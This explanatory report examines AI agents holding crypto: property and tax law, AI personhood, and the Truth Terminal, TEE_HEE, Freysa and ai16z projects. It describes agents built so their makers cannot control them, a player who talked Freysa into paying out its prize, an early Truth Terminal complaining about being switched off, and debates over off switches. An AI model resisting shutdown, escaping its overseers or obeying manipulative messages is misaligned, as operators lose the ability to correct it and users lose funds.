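Legal systems have long had rules for property whose owner has died, dissolved or disappeared. In England, the property of a dissolved company becomes *bona vacantia*, Latin for "ownerless goods", and passes to the Crown. The Crown can refuse it. If a court restores the company within the time limit, usually six years, the company can recover the property or its value. In the United States, the similar doctrine of escheat gives the state the property of people who die with no will and no heirs.

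These rules would matter if a court decided that Ana's company had dissolved. An English company in the same position would immediately lose its money to the Crown by law, but the official in charge would still have to obtain the private key to move it.

Separate American laws on unclaimed property cover forgotten bank balances. After a period without contact, often three to five years, the bank has to hand the money to a state, which keeps it for the owner. Some states have extended these laws to crypto. The laws work because a state can order a bank or an exchange to hand over the property, but an immutable contract has no such holder. The Supreme Court's rule for deciding which state gets the money also fails. It gives priority to the state of the owner's last known address, then to the state where the holder is incorporated, and a contract with anonymous depositors has no known address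 and no incorporated holder.

TheDAO Security Fund is a more realistic candidate. For years its unclaimed ether sat in a contract. Now that the curators have moved and staked it, a state could more plausibly argue that they are the holders and should report it. The curators could answer that they don't know who the claimants are or where they live. The claimants haven't necessarily lost anything by waiting, because American common law requires both neglect and an intention to give up property before it counts as abandoned.

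An abandoned bicycle can get a new owner when someone picks it up, and abandoned crypto could get one when someone finds the keys. By Willett's reasoning, nobody can own the Tornado Cash pools, so they aren't abandoned in this sense, and it is hard to see how a state could inherit them.

### Who pays the tax

Tax on business income normally falls on a company or on its owners. In the United States, if an unregistered DAO with two or more members runs a business, it is taxed as a partnership by default, provided it counts as an entity for tax purposes. The partners owe tax on their shares of the profit even when the DAO pays them nothing.

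Suppose a DAO makes $10 million and keeps all of it. A holder with 1% of the DAO has $100,000 of taxable income and, at a rate of 30%, owes $30,000:

1% × $10 million × 30% = $30,000

A holder in that position will want a payout large enough to cover the tax bill. If the DAO has a wrapper that elects to pay tax as a corporation, the wrapper owes 21% of the profit, or $2.1 million, and holders owe nothing until they receive something, which makes it much easier for the DAO to save. A DUNA has "nonprofit" in its name, but it must qualify separately for exemption from federal tax.

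Federal tax regulations classify a business by whether it has one owner or at least two, so they have no category for a memberless company like Ana's. The tax authorities could treat it as a corporation and tax it directly, or argue that Ana never gave up control. Someone who puts money in a trust and keeps the power to take it back owes tax on the trust's income, so if Ana kept an upgrade key, it would be evidence that she owes tax on the company's income.

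If the $100,000 is in an immutable contract with no company around it, there is no obvious taxpayer for the interest until it reaches the library. The library then has income, though it is probably exempt. The Internal Revenue Service ruled in 2023 that people owe tax on staking rewards once they have "dominion and control" over them, but the contract was built so that nobody would have such control.

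Tax authorities also depend on reports from banks, employers and brokers. In April 2025 Congress repealed a rule that would have made the operators of some decentralized trading websites report their users' sales.

### AI as a legal person

Current law doesn't let an AI agent own property itself, which is why it needs a company or an immutable contract. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that when AI software causes harm, courts look to its developers and operators. In 2025, for example, a federal judge in Florida let a product liability case proceed against the developers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide.

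At least three US states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho passed a law in 2022 denying personhood to AI, animals and the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. In 2024, Utah barred its government bodies, including courts, from recognizing AI, plants, bodies of water or the weather as legal persons.

These laws wouldn't necessarily stop Bayern's company, because the legal person in that scheme is an LLC. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 aimed to close this gap by forbidding AI systems from owning property or serving as a company's director, officer or manager.

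Qu and colleagues consider a limited form of personhood for AI agents that fund themselves and run without their developers. They reason that someone harmed by such an agent needs a defendant with money, and that it may be impossible to trace the harm to a person after the agent has changed its own code and copied itself. The agent could owe damages and have to carry insurance without having human rights. But they warn that full personhood could shield people who build harmful agents from liability. They would keep those people liable as well, especially anyone who left out required safeguards.

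For now, people who want an AI agent to have assets use an ordinary legal entity, as the creator of the chatbot Truth Terminal did with a nonprofit.

### A key that no court can seize

Most legal remedies work through people. If a person holds the key to a disputed wallet, a judge can order them to hand over the money and jail them for contempt until they do. A judge can't jail a smart contract, and the operator of a secure enclave can't hand over a key that has never left the hardware.

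Courts and regulators therefore target whatever else the operation depends on. Orrick granted the CFTC's request to shut down Ooki DAO's website, and wrote that this might be the only way to give his ban any effect. According to McGinley's statement, the order also covered companies providing the site's web hosting or domain name. Taking down a website makes a service harder to find, but the contracts stay on the blockchain, and anyone who knows how can still send them a transaction.

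The sanctions on Tornado Cash had the same weakness. Willett noted that the pools kept running and that the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money. But law-abiding Americans had to apply for a licence to withdraw their own deposits. They could also break the rules by accident, because a stranger could send them ether from a pool and nobody can refuse a payment on Ethereum.

Qu and colleagues propose attaching an AI agent's legal duties to its assets, so that the authorities could freeze or seize its funds. That is feasible if the agent keeps its money at an exchange, or in a stablecoin whose issuer can freeze it. If the agent holds ether under its own key, freezing the ether would require the kind of agreement among Ethereum's users that followed the 2016 theft.

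They expect liability to deter careful developers more than anonymous or malicious ones, and an agent may keep running after its developer is no longer involved. They suggest making it harder for agents to operate, for example by watching for software that rents unusual amounts of computing power or by checking that customers are human. A hosting company can also switch off the agent's server under a court order. But if the server held the only copy of the key, nobody can then use the agent's funds to pay its victims.

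## Truth Terminal and Freysa: who holds an AI agent's keys

A court that wants to seize an AI agent's money first has to find out who has the key. Andy Ayrey, a designer from New Zealand, holds the key for Truth Terminal, a chatbot he created that became famous in 2024 as the first AI millionaire. Other developers have used secure enclaves to build agents whose keys no person can read, but those agents still depend on people who can update them, host them or switch them off. Most companies that sell wallets for AI agents prefer that the agent never have the key.

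### Where Truth Terminal's money came from

Ayrey had set up several copies of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Opus to hold long conversations with each other. Among other things, they produced a spoof religion based on an obscene internet picture. He trained another model, Llama 70b, on conversations with Claude, and in June 2024 it began posting on X as Truth Terminal.

The next month the account and Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, discussed whether he would buy the bot and set it free. Andreessen suggested a grant instead. The bot replied with a budget that included a better processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for retraining its model, $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security" and a stipend for its creator. Andreessen sent 0.866 bitcoin, worth just over $50,000. Whoever controlled the wallet then moved most of the bitcoin through a series of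 other wallets, Ettinger reported that October in *Is an AI that developed its own meme-based religion about to become*.

Much more money came from a memecoin, a token with no business behind it that people trade for the joke and in the hope of a higher price. In October 2024, people with no known connection to Ayrey created one based on the spoof religion and called it Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT. Its price jumped when Truth Terminal posted about it, and many holders sent tokens to the bot as gifts. When Ettinger wrote, the bot's wallet contained just under $500,000. index.vn's *AI bot that posts unusual content receives $50,000 in bitcoin* put the wallet at about $40 million six months after the grant. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) reports that GOAT reached a total value of $1 billion in December 2024.

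A viral post in October had described the bot as worth $150 million, but that was roughly the value of all the GOAT in existence, most of which belonged to traders. Sceptics also pointed out that the bot hadn't made its money by trading. People had given it tokens, some of which had risen in price. The gifts were outside capital rather than income, although one could argue that the donors were paying for publicity, since a post from the account raised the price of the coins they had kept.

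### Why one study counts only $17,485

Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026), in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, a study of AI agents that invest in crypto, list Truth Terminal with $17,485 under management on 30 November 2025. Falling prices explain part of the difference. The agent tokens they followed had dropped 93% on average from their peaks, and the worst had dropped 99%. But even a 99% fall would have left far more than $17,485:

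$40,000,000 × 1% = $400,000

The rest of the gap is probably due to holdings that outsiders can't see. Yu and colleagues place Truth Terminal among the projects that describe their trades on dashboards or social media but don't give the blockchain addresses needed to check them. The bitcoin had already passed through several wallets in 2024. So $17,485 is more likely to be the balance of one visible wallet than the total Ayrey holds for the bot.

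In a separate part of the study, Yu and colleagues tracked a treasury that they attribute to Truth Terminal. By the end of February 2026, the treasury's investments had lost money overall, although traders of the bot's token were up a combined $24.1 million. Without a full list of addresses, nobody outside the project can work out how much of the fortune is left.

### What Ayrey controls

In October 2024, people were already calling Truth Terminal a millionaire, but the bot couldn't see its own balance. Ayrey said he was going to add software that would let it check the wallet and act on what it found. Hu and colleagues describe Truth Terminal as a chatbot that independently manages its wallet, which can't have been true then. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free*, an AI company's account of a rival design, points out that Ayrey has the private key and the X account's password, so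 he could act in the bot's name without anyone noticing.

Ayrey also has a say in what the bot posts. In CIP's interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, the bot's "human operator" explains that the model generates branching continuations and he selects among them. He says he doesn't write posts himself, and by October 2024 he had deleted only two. But a single post can move a market, so if the model drafts ten posts and one praises a coin, the person who picks that post can make the coin's holders richer, including the bot.

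For Truth Terminal, the questions about withdrawing, benefiting and stopping have fairly clear answers:

- Ayrey can withdraw the money, because he has the key.
- Nobody has a binding right to benefit from it. The bot's budget covered its own upkeep and a stipend for Ayrey, but he didn't have to follow the budget.
- Ayrey can stop the bot. He told CIP that an early version had complained about being turned off whenever he finished playing with it. X could also suspend the account, which would cut the bot off from the audience that sends it money.

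Ayrey didn't want to remain in this position. Hu and colleagues report that he considered putting the assets in a charitable trust, with a board of trustees to help the bot "mature". He compared the bot to a teenage boy who blows up letterboxes when he's bored. The plan now is for a nonprofit, Truth Collective, to own the wallets until AIs can legally own property. That could take a long time, because several US states have ruled out legal personhood for AI.

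Moving the wallets to a nonprofit would separate the money from Ayrey's own, and nonprofit law could hold the directors to a purpose. But the nonprofit would then legally own the money. The bot would have about as much power over it as a child has over a trust fund, and perhaps less, because a child usually gains control of the fund as an adult.

### How an enclave makes a key that nobody can read

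Even a full list of Truth Terminal's wallets wouldn't show who was spending the money, because a blockchain records only that a transaction was signed with the right key. Yu and colleagues looked at four agent projects with public addresses and couldn't tell whether software or a person had approved the transactions. Ayrey could promise to delete his copy of the key, but he couldn't prove that he had.

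With an enclave, no person sees the key in the first place. The process goes roughly as follows:

1. The operator starts the agent's program inside the enclave. The processor seals off that part of its memory, so neither the operator nor the company that owns the computer can look inside or change the program while it runs.
2. The processor calculates a hash, the short fingerprint of the program and its settings.
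3. The program generates a random private key and works out the matching wallet address. It publishes the address and keeps the key inside the enclave.
4. The processor produces an attestation, a signed statement that contains the program's hash and whatever the program has asked to include, such as the address. The signature can be traced to the chip's manufacturer, for example Intel.

Anyone can then download the program's published source code, check that nothing in it reveals the key, build it and compare the hash with the one in the attestation. If the two match, the program behind that address is the one they read. If the developer had added a line that emailed them the key, the hash would be different.

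This replaces trust in the operator with trust in the chip and the code. *Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets* notes that the protection fails if someone compromises the enclave, and a thief who did so could take the money without leaving any sign of a break-in on the blockchain. An attestation proves only which program is running, so a badly designed agent can get one as easily as a good one.

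Updates are awkward too. An enclave typically encrypts its saved data with a key specific to that processor and that version of the program, so neither a corrected version nor another machine can read it. Unless the developers build in a way to pass the secrets on, a bug is permanent and the money can be lost if the computer breaks. If they do build one in, whoever decides when to use it regains some control over the agent.

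### TEE_HEE's week alone

In 2024, people from Nous Research and Flashbots, an Ethereum research company, tried to build an agent that could prove its makers weren't controlling it. They called it TEE_HEE, after "trusted execution environment", another name for an enclave. It posted on X every half hour and could send and receive ether.

The program could generate its own key for the wallet. The X account was harder, because X lets people recover an account by email or phone. The makers gave the program the password to an email account that had no recovery options. The program changed that password, logged in to X and changed the password there. Then it linked X to the email account, removed any phone number, disconnected other apps and signed out every other device. The attestation included the account's name, so followers could check that the program had taken it over.

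The makers kept a way to regain access to the account. After seven days, the program printed the account's passwords in a log that its human administrator could read. The makers could also shut the agent down at any time because it ran on one machine.

The language model was also outside the enclave. TEE_HEE sent its questions to OpenRouter, a service that gives programs access to many models, and the makers had to trust OpenRouter to return genuine answers. Anyone who could alter those answers could have influenced what TEE_HEE posted, and perhaps what it paid for, without access to the key. Running an open model inside an enclave would remove this weakness, and some newer graphics chips support enclaves.

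Hu and colleagues say the experiment showed economic self-sustainability. That seems generous, since Nous Research describes no source of income and stresses that the agent had no connection to any token. Still, for a week outsiders could verify that the agent's makers were unable to post in its name, which Ayrey's followers have never been able to verify for Truth Terminal.

### Freysa: guarding a prize from the public

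Freysa is an AI agent that Srikar Varadaraj, the founder of a company called Eternis, launched as a game in November 2024. The agent had a pot of money to guard, and anyone could pay to send it a message and try to talk it into handing the money over. The first message cost $10 and each one after that cost 0.78% more, up to a limit of $4,500. The pot received 70% of the fees. By the 482nd message the price was about $420:

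$10 × 1.0078^481 ≈ $420

After 482 messages, a player known as p0pular.eth won $47,316 by misleading the agent about what its payment function did, according to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge*. Nobody stole a key or broke into a computer. An enclave can keep a key from the operator, but the agent has to be able to use it, so anyone who can persuade the agent can spend its money. By early 2025 the game and its successors had paid out $103,000 over five rounds, according to onchainlu's *Freysa*. These losses were part of the entertainment, but an agent with a serious treasury would face the same kind of attack from people who didn't announce themselves as players.

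By then Freysa's keys were in enclaves on Amazon's cloud service, and a committee controlled updates. Committee members propose changes and publish the code, and a minimum number of them must approve each change. A new enclave then starts with the updated program. The old enclave checks the new one's attestation and passes on the agent's memory, and the new enclave generates fresh keys. Between updates, neither the committee nor Varadaraj can interfere with the program.

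A large enough part of the committee could still take the money by approving a program that paid it out, though they would have to publish the code first, which would make this hard to do secretly. People who control an upgradeable contract have similar power. How ownerless Freysa's treasury is therefore depends on the committee's honesty.

Freysa's *Unleash Your Sovereign Agent* gives other developers instructions for using the same design, in which the operator still does a lot. The operator rents a server from Amazon, starts the enclave and can stop it with a single command. To move the agent's secrets to a new enclave, the operator must name a committee's shared wallet and set how many members must approve. The instructions set no minimum, so a committee of one appears to be possible. The operator also copies a settings file into the enclave at the start, and so already knows any password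 in it.

| | Truth Terminal | TEE_HEE | Freysa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the wallet key | Ayrey | The program in the enclave | The program in the enclave |
| Who can update it | Ayrey | Nobody in the first week, then its administrator | A committee |
| Where it runs | On a set-up that Ayrey manages | On one machine run by its makers | On Amazon's servers |
| Who can switch it off | Ayrey | Its makers | Its operator, or Amazon |

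Freysa also relied on people to pay for access to its language model, which onchainlu said contradicted the project's aim. The trading pool for its token, FAI, comes closer to having no owner. At launch, the whole supply of about 8.2 billion FAI went on the market, and the pool paired FAI with 30.1 ether. Whoever set up the pool then destroyed the receipts needed to withdraw the deposit. Traders can still swap FAI and ether, but nobody can close the pool and take what's in it. However, Freysa's expenses aren't paid from the pool.

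### Why people build agents they can't control

Hu and colleagues interviewed 13 people with experience of agents of this kind, mostly developers and founders, and analysed ten public talks. The researchers found many of the interviewees through other interviewees, so the group leaned towards enthusiasts. The reason most interviewees gave for wanting an agent to have its own key was that they didn't trust other people with it.

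A crypto project's founders often keep a large block of its tokens and sell them once the price has risen, leaving everyone else with the loss. One developer said investors trust agents that hold their own keys because no human can do this to them. Another interviewee liked the idea of a program that carries out a group's decisions for years as people come and go, without anyone having to get up at 3 a.m. to sign a transaction. Several valued the public record, which lets anyone check whether an agent has paid for what the members approved.

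Hu and colleagues list deception among the known faults of language models, so another developer was too hopeful in telling them that "AIs are not going to trick people like humans do." People can also trick the models. In Spore.fun, an experiment with agents that have to pay for themselves, people posted so often about an agent's supposed holdings that it came to treat a token as its own.

Some interviewees doubted that the agents were very independent. A manager at a crypto finance company pointed out that the models run elsewhere and that the agents mostly interact with people on ordinary commercial platforms. A game developer said most agents would collapse if somebody cut off their data or their access to a model. Freysa's reliance on human-funded access to its model supports this, although such reliance is less of a constraint now that anyone can download good models.

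Responsibility bothered them more. One developer's team ran an agent associated with a coin that somebody else had launched. The developer thought the team was legally responsible for whatever the agent did, because the team could keep it running or shut it down. Giving up that power might reduce the team's liability, but then nobody could step in when something went wrong.

Hu and colleagues call this the governance dilemma. People put an agent in an enclave because they don't trust humans not to tamper with it, but the language model inside can make mistakes, and the enclave also stops people from correcting them. If the developers build in an off switch, users have to trust whoever controls it, but without one, a faulty agent may keep spending until its money runs out. Even after someone uses the switch, it's very hard to prove that no copy of the program will start up again somewhere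 else.

The interviewees had partial answers. One team automatically stopped an agent when its token's market value had been falling for two weeks. Another developer suggested human "counsellors" who could veto unusual or risky actions. Hu and colleagues discuss registries that would record how each agent had behaved, so that the companies and networks that host agents could refuse the bad ones. With such a registry, hosts acting together would have much of the power that the enclave was supposed to take from any single host.

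The dilemma is less stark if stopping an agent and taking its money are separate powers. A committee could have a switch that halts the program but no access to the key, much as ENS's Security Council can cancel a payment but can't make one. Its members wouldn't own the money, though they could still misuse the switch, for example by demanding a fee for not using it. So that a permanent halt doesn't strand the funds, the developers could keep them in a smart contract that lets anyone send them to a named charity once the agent has been inactive for a year.

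### Wallets that the user owns

Commercial products take the opposite approach. In June 2026 the crypto exchange Coinbase launched Coinbase for Agents, which lets assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT trade and pay for things. Riley (2026) explains in *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money* that users connect an existing Coinbase account and set spending limits. They can ask the agent for a single recommendation, have it make one trade a day for a week, or give it an investment idea and let it carry out a strategy. The agent can also pay a few cents for a piece of research without a subscription.

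A cautious user can put, say, $500 in an isolated portfolio, and the agent can't access anything else. The user keeps any profit and can withdraw the $500 or disconnect the agent. The agent may make every trade by itself, but like a hired fund manager, it doesn't own the money.

Enclaves are common in these products too, but they serve a different purpose. MetaMask's *design server wallets* describes an enclave that withholds the wallet's key from the agent. The agent has a separate key that proves only its identity. To make a payment, it sends a request, and the software in the enclave checks the request against the wallet's rules before signing. A stranger who talked such an agent into giving away its money, as p0pular.eth did with Freysa, would get no more than the rules allowed.

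Allen and colleagues dispute companies' frequent claim that a wallet makes an AI agent autonomous. They argue that a wallet doesn't make a model more intelligent, and that programs could already use ordinary payment systems. They distinguish an agent's ability to decide for itself from its ability to keep running when somebody wants it to stop. Current agents have a good deal of the first ability, but a wallet doesn't give them the second, because an administrator can still shut down the server.

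*Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of AI agents on blockchains, sorts them by how much they can do without a person's approval. Most of the systems it covers give advice or make transactions within limits set by a person. Agents that manage their own funds and cover their costs with income from the blockchain are among the rarest. An obvious reason is that the people who pay for an agent generally want it to work for them, and want their money back if it doesn't.

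Some companies sell tools for what they call sovereign agents. EigenCloud's *Building for the Agentic Era* advertises a toolkit for agents that earn revenue, hold stablecoins and have their own private keys. The toolkit also lets the builder define who can upgrade the agent and under what circumstances. Builders who name themselves keep control of the agent, much as a founder who holds all the voting shares keeps control of a company.

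## ai16z and other AI funds financed by selling tokens

ai16z attracted far more money than any other AI agent set up to invest on people's behalf. The developer Shaw Walters launched it on the Solana blockchain on 24 October 2024. Its name is a play on a16z, short for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Walters modelled the agent, called "AI Marc", on the firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen, who had given Truth Terminal its bitcoin. AI Marc was supposed to become a better investor than Andreessen. Within three months the fund's tokens were worth $2.7 billion. In August 2026, after giving what was left of the treasury to holders who had sued, Walters declared the token dead.

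### How ai16z raised its money

ai16z started on daos.fun, a website where anyone can set up an investment fund. A new fund has a week to raise money in SOL, Solana's coin, and everyone pays the same price, as blocmates' *A beginner’s guide to daos.fun* explains. The fund's creator then takes control of the money, and the tokens go on sale to the wider public. Funds last for a year at most. After that, holders can exchange their tokens for a share of the assets.

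According to ChainCatcher, ai16z raised 420.69 SOL, worth less than $100,000 at the time. One buyer, known as Elijah, spent 80 SOL and ended up with 17% of the tokens. According to ai16z's own account of its first week, Elijah gave some of them to Walters, who hadn't managed to buy any, and later donated 11% of the supply to a fund for developers.

Most of the early treasury came from gifts. Walters had already created another agent and its token, degenai, and ai16z received a large amount of that token. Three days after its own launch, the fund had about $1 million in assets, mainly degenai, according to The Block's *Marc Andreessen shoutouts help AI-powered VC fund ai16z to nearly $100 million* (2024). The fund had also committed 8% of its profits to buying more degenai, which would support the price of its largest holding.

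Andreessen noticed the project and posted "GAUNTLET THROWN" on X. The market value of ai16z (the token price times the number of tokens) briefly reached $96.6 million, nearly 100 times the fund's assets.

### Who made the trades

The plan was for members with enough tokens to pitch investments to AI Marc in a group chat. The agent would record how much it would have made by following each person's tips, and give more weight to people whose tips did well and to people with more tokens. The team planned to test the system, then run it with imaginary money, then let it trade with real money. Eventually the agent would run in a secure enclave and control its own wallet.

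At the start, people made the trades. The project promised in its FAQ that AI Marc would trade by itself "in the near future". Protos' *Marc Andreessen’s crypto-trading AI breakthrough is human-operated* reported within days of the launch that no fund on daos.fun had an AI in charge.

Walters later told ChainCatcher that AI Marc was conducting trades. By January 2025 the project's website advertised autonomous trading and more than $25 million under management (ElizaOS, *Autonomous Investing by AI Agents*). Both claims may have been true, but outsiders could not check whether the trading was autonomous. The code for Eliza, the agent's software framework, is public, but trading is an optional add-on and each agent's settings are private. The wallet's public record would also look the same whether the agent or Walters signed the trades.

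The Eliza team itself doubted the agent's ability, telling Yu and colleagues in an interview that language models "cannot trade well" without human insight.

### Over a hundred times the assets

The token's market value peaked at $2.72 billion on 9 January 2025, by Yu and colleagues' figures, while the treasury never exceeded $23 million. There were about 1.1 billion tokens:

$2.72 billion ÷ 1.1 billion = $2.47 per token

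$23 million ÷ 1.1 billion = $0.02 of assets per token

Buyers at $2.47 were mostly paying for things the fund didn't have yet. Many programmers had adopted Eliza, but it was free for anyone to use. There was talk of a launchpad for new agents, which Bankless suggested could collect fees and require users to lock up ai16z tokens. Bankless also reported that the team was considering buybacks. According to MEXC, a crypto exchange, a lawsuit later alleged that neither the software nor the project had ever produced revenue.

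The fund's design also did little to bring the price down. Nobody could give ai16z two cents' worth of assets and get a new token to sell for $2.47, so the price could stay high for as long as buyers were enthusiastic. When a token instead sells for less than its share of the assets, traders can buy it and wait to redeem it, as they did with Nouns.

### The crash and the settlement

ai16z became ElizaOS in January 2025 after Andreessen Horowitz objected to the name. By March its token had lost 92% of its peak value.

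Under its original terms, the fund should have expired on 24 October 2025. Around that time, the team replaced the token with a new one and increased the supply from 1.1 billion to 11 billion. According to ClaimDepot's *They Named It After a Top VC Firm*, the lawsuit alleged that existing holders received only 60% of the new tokens and that the other 40% went to private investors, the team and entities that the defendants controlled.

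That suit, filed in New York in April 2026, accused Walters and others of advertising an AI-managed fund while running it themselves. The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026) reports that Walters called the claim ridiculous but said the project couldn't afford to fight it. The team settled by handing over the remaining treasury, so no court decided who had been making the trades. But the settlement does show that the people running the project controlled the money, since they were able to give all of it away. Walters kept the rights to the software and plans to continue developing it without a token.

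### Launching an agent on Virtuals

ai16z sold its first tokens at a single price. Virtuals Protocol, which began selling agent tokens the same month, uses a bonding curve, a formula that raises the price a little with every purchase and lowers it with every sale. By September 2025 people had used it to launch more than 17,000 agents.

A creator pays a fee of 100 VIRTUAL, the platform's coin, to launch an agent. The fee was worth about $150 when the online guide *Virtuals* appeared. The agent gets a token with a supply of 1 billion. In the guide's example, a creator who spends 2,000 VIRTUAL at launch receives 24.8% of the tokens.

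Those numbers fit a simple rule, in which the tokens left in the pool multiplied by the VIRTUAL in the pool always give the same result. The pool begins with 1 billion tokens and counts as if it already contained 6,000 VIRTUAL. After a 1% fee, the creator's 2,000 adds 1,980, for a total of 7,980:

1 billion × 6,000 ÷ 7,980 ≈ 752 million tokens left in the pool

The creator gets the other 248 million. Suppose a second buyer then spends the same amount, and afterwards both of them sell, the creator first:

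| | VIRTUAL paid or received | Tokens | Market value afterwards, in VIRTUAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creator buys | pays 2,000 | 248 million | 10,600 |
| Second buyer buys | pays 2,000 | 149 million | 16,500 |
| Creator sells | receives 2,877 | 248 million | 8,300 |
| Second buyer sells | receives 1,044 | 149 million | 6,000 |

The creator makes 877 VIRTUAL, the second buyer loses 956, and the difference goes to fees. The only money coming in is what these two people pay, so one can gain only at the other's expense. At its peak, the token has a market value of 16,500 VIRTUAL, or about $25,000, although the buyers have put in less than $6,000.

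When a token reaches 42,000 VIRTUAL, the platform moves its pool to Uniswap and locks it for ten years, according to Forkast. While locked, the pool is close to ownerless, like the pool for Freysa's token, but the agent can't use it to pay its bills.

The creator's income comes from trading fees instead. TokenRadar's *Virtuals Protocol (VIRTUAL)* puts the creator's share at 70% once the token has moved to Uniswap. If the fee is still 1%, $1 million of trading earns the creator $7,000, whether or not the agent does anything useful. Coin Bureau reports that agents on Virtuals can now also do paid work without issuing a token.

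The gap between price and assets could be even wider here than at ai16z. An agent called Axelrod had a peak market value of $22.7 million, but its treasury never held more than $2,244. Yu and colleagues contrast such ratios of market value to assets, more than 10,000 in Axelrod's case, with ratios below 1 for Uniswap and the lender now called Sky. That comparison isn't quite fair, because they count customers' deposits as assets for those two businesses. They make a better comparison with listed companies that exist to hold crypto, which usually trade at one to three times the value of their holdings.

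### Who won and who lost

ai16z and Axelrod are two of the 10 projects that Yu and colleagues profiled. They had started with more than 1,900 crypto projects labelled as AI and found 1,035 that claimed to use it for investing or trading, then picked 10 large ones of different kinds. Only three actively traded a pool of money: ai16z, Axelrod and Alpha Arena, a contest in which language models trade with the organizers' funds. Two others put users' money into lending and similar products. The remaining five gave advice or simulated trades. Yu and colleagues couldn't verify that software was making the trades at any of them, and the Virtuals team told them that few agents on its platform were capable of advanced trading.

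They then analysed 11 treasuries on Solana and the 925,323 wallets that had held the matching tokens, from October 2024 onwards. They compared each wallet's balance at the end of each day with the day before, treated any increase as a purchase and any decrease as a sale, and applied that day's price. At the end of February 2026, the treasuries had a net gain of $34.3 million, counting unsold assets at market prices, while token holders had a net loss of $191.7 million.

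The holders' loss is the difference between two much larger sums. The most successful 1% of profitable wallets, 2,590 in all, made $1.81 billion, which was 81.4% of all gains. Total gains and losses must therefore have been roughly:

$1.81 billion ÷ 0.814 ≈ $2.22 billion gained

$2.22 billion + $0.19 billion = $2.41 billion lost

Most of the money lost went to other traders. About 62% of wallets lost money and 28% made money. The median ai16z wallet lost $3.93, while one ai16z trader made $158.2 million.

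Most of the net loss comes from a single project, Aiccelerate DAO, whose 9,982 wallets lost an average of $16,614 each:

9,982 × $16,614 ≈ $166 million

ai16z's holders lost only $14 each on average. The headline contrast between winning treasuries and losing holders is therefore less general than it sounds, and Yu and colleagues themselves stress that results varied from project to project.

The method counts gifts as trades, which can distort both totals. If a fund is given $10,000 of tokens, their price rises tenfold, and the fund then gives them to its developers, the method would record a purchase at $10,000, a sale at $100,000 and a profit of $90,000, although the fund received no money. This matters for ai16z because it received much of its treasury as gifts. Yu and colleagues describe the treasuries as retaining their gains, but the assets they list for ai16z on 30 November 2025 total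 only $138,957.

### Whether the agents traded well

Yu and colleagues compared the agents' tokens with SOL. Between October 2024 and November 2025, SOL fell 54% from its highest point to its lowest, while the tokens fell an average of 93% from their peaks.

This shows that the tokens were a bad investment, but it is weak evidence about how well the agents traded. A token priced at a hundred times the value of the assets behind it can collapse even if the fund's manager does well. The study doesn't compare the treasuries' own returns with what they would have earned by holding SOL, so it doesn't show whether any agent traded well.

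Yu and colleagues do cite tests elsewhere. In one, most AI agents failed to beat buying and holding shares of the large American companies in the Dow Jones index over four months. In another, which included crypto, models that were generally more capable weren't reliably better at trading. Models have improved a great deal since these 2025 tests, but other traders can use the better models too, which makes it harder for any one agent to profit from them.

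A fund like ai16z also has problems that a smarter model wouldn't solve. Every project with a visible treasury had at least one coin with a total market value below $10 million among its main holdings, and selling much of such a coin pushes its price down. Public wallets let members check on an agent, but they also let other traders see what it is doing and buy ahead of it, which costs the members money. Yu and colleagues cite a mathematical proof that a collective fund run by an algorithm can't both treat its members fairly and avoid losing profit to outsiders in this way.

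The study covers one boom and one crash, and it excludes Virtuals agents from the profit figures because buyers had to obtain VIRTUAL first. Two of its three authors work at Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm. Their findings are unflattering to the industry, so their employer gives no obvious reason to distrust the numbers. Their interpretation deserves more caution. They note that the pattern of gains resembles a Ponzi scheme's, but attribute it to an immature market rather than to a flaw in the business model.

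### What happened after the crash

The tokens didn't recover in 2026. Shen and colleagues identified 275 AI-agent tokens that had a market value in April 2025, three months after ai16z's peak, and checked them again on 1 September 2026. Their combined value had fallen by 36.4%, from $18.05 billion to $11.48 billion. About 71% of the tokens still traded, and most of the decline came from these tokens losing value. In a smaller group of projects prominent in 2025, the median trading or portfolio agent's token had kept 9% of its value, though only a few projects were in that category.

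Programmers often kept working on software after the token that had paid for it lost most of its value. Among 364 projects with both a token and public code, Shen and colleagues found 107 that still had active programmers although the token was worth less than $1 million in total. Eliza now also has active programmers and a token worth less than that.

ai16z wasn't the only one of the 11 funds to end up in court. In February 2026 a plaintiff sued the people behind another, Zerebro, alleging in *Beckwith v. Yu* (2026) that they had never built an autonomous agent.

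### Speculators' money and reinvested profit

ai16z went from under $100,000 to $23 million in about three months. Investing alone would have taken far longer. At a profit of 20% a year, all of it reinvested, the same growth takes about 30 years:

$100,000 × 1.2^30 ≈ $23.7 million

The fund's growth came from gifts and rising token prices, both of which depended on a steady supply of new buyers. At the peak price, the fund could in principle have doubled its treasury in an afternoon by selling 10 million new tokens, less than 1% of the supply. Because that gain would have come from token sales, it would not have shown whether an AI can invest.

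Money from speculators can still buy productive assets, just as a start-up can build a factory with money from selling shares. If ai16z had converted $23 million into ether and staked it at May 2026's rate of 2.74%, it would have earned about $630,000 a year, enough to run an agent for a long time without finding another buyer. But its largest holdings included degenai and its own token, which rose and fell in the same boom and crash, and it probably couldn't have sold them for anything close to $23 million.

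Selling tokens also gives buyers a claim on the money. ai16z's token buyers expected the fund to make them richer, and when it didn't, some of them sued and took the treasury. An agent that grows by reinvesting its own profit adds no new claimants. But it needs to make a profit from customers or trading, and nobody has shown that any of these 11 funds did.

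## AI agents left to pay their own running costs

ai16z lived on speculators' money. An AI agent with no token buyers and no sponsor has to find customers, or it stops when its money runs out. Qu and colleagues use the term "self-sovereign agent" for an AI system that keeps itself running without continuing help from people, and they consider such agents a near-term possibility. So far, the agents that people have set up to live this way have earned very little. Sami, the best documented of them, took in about $55 in 85 days and cost roughly $15 a day to run.

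### What an agent has to cover

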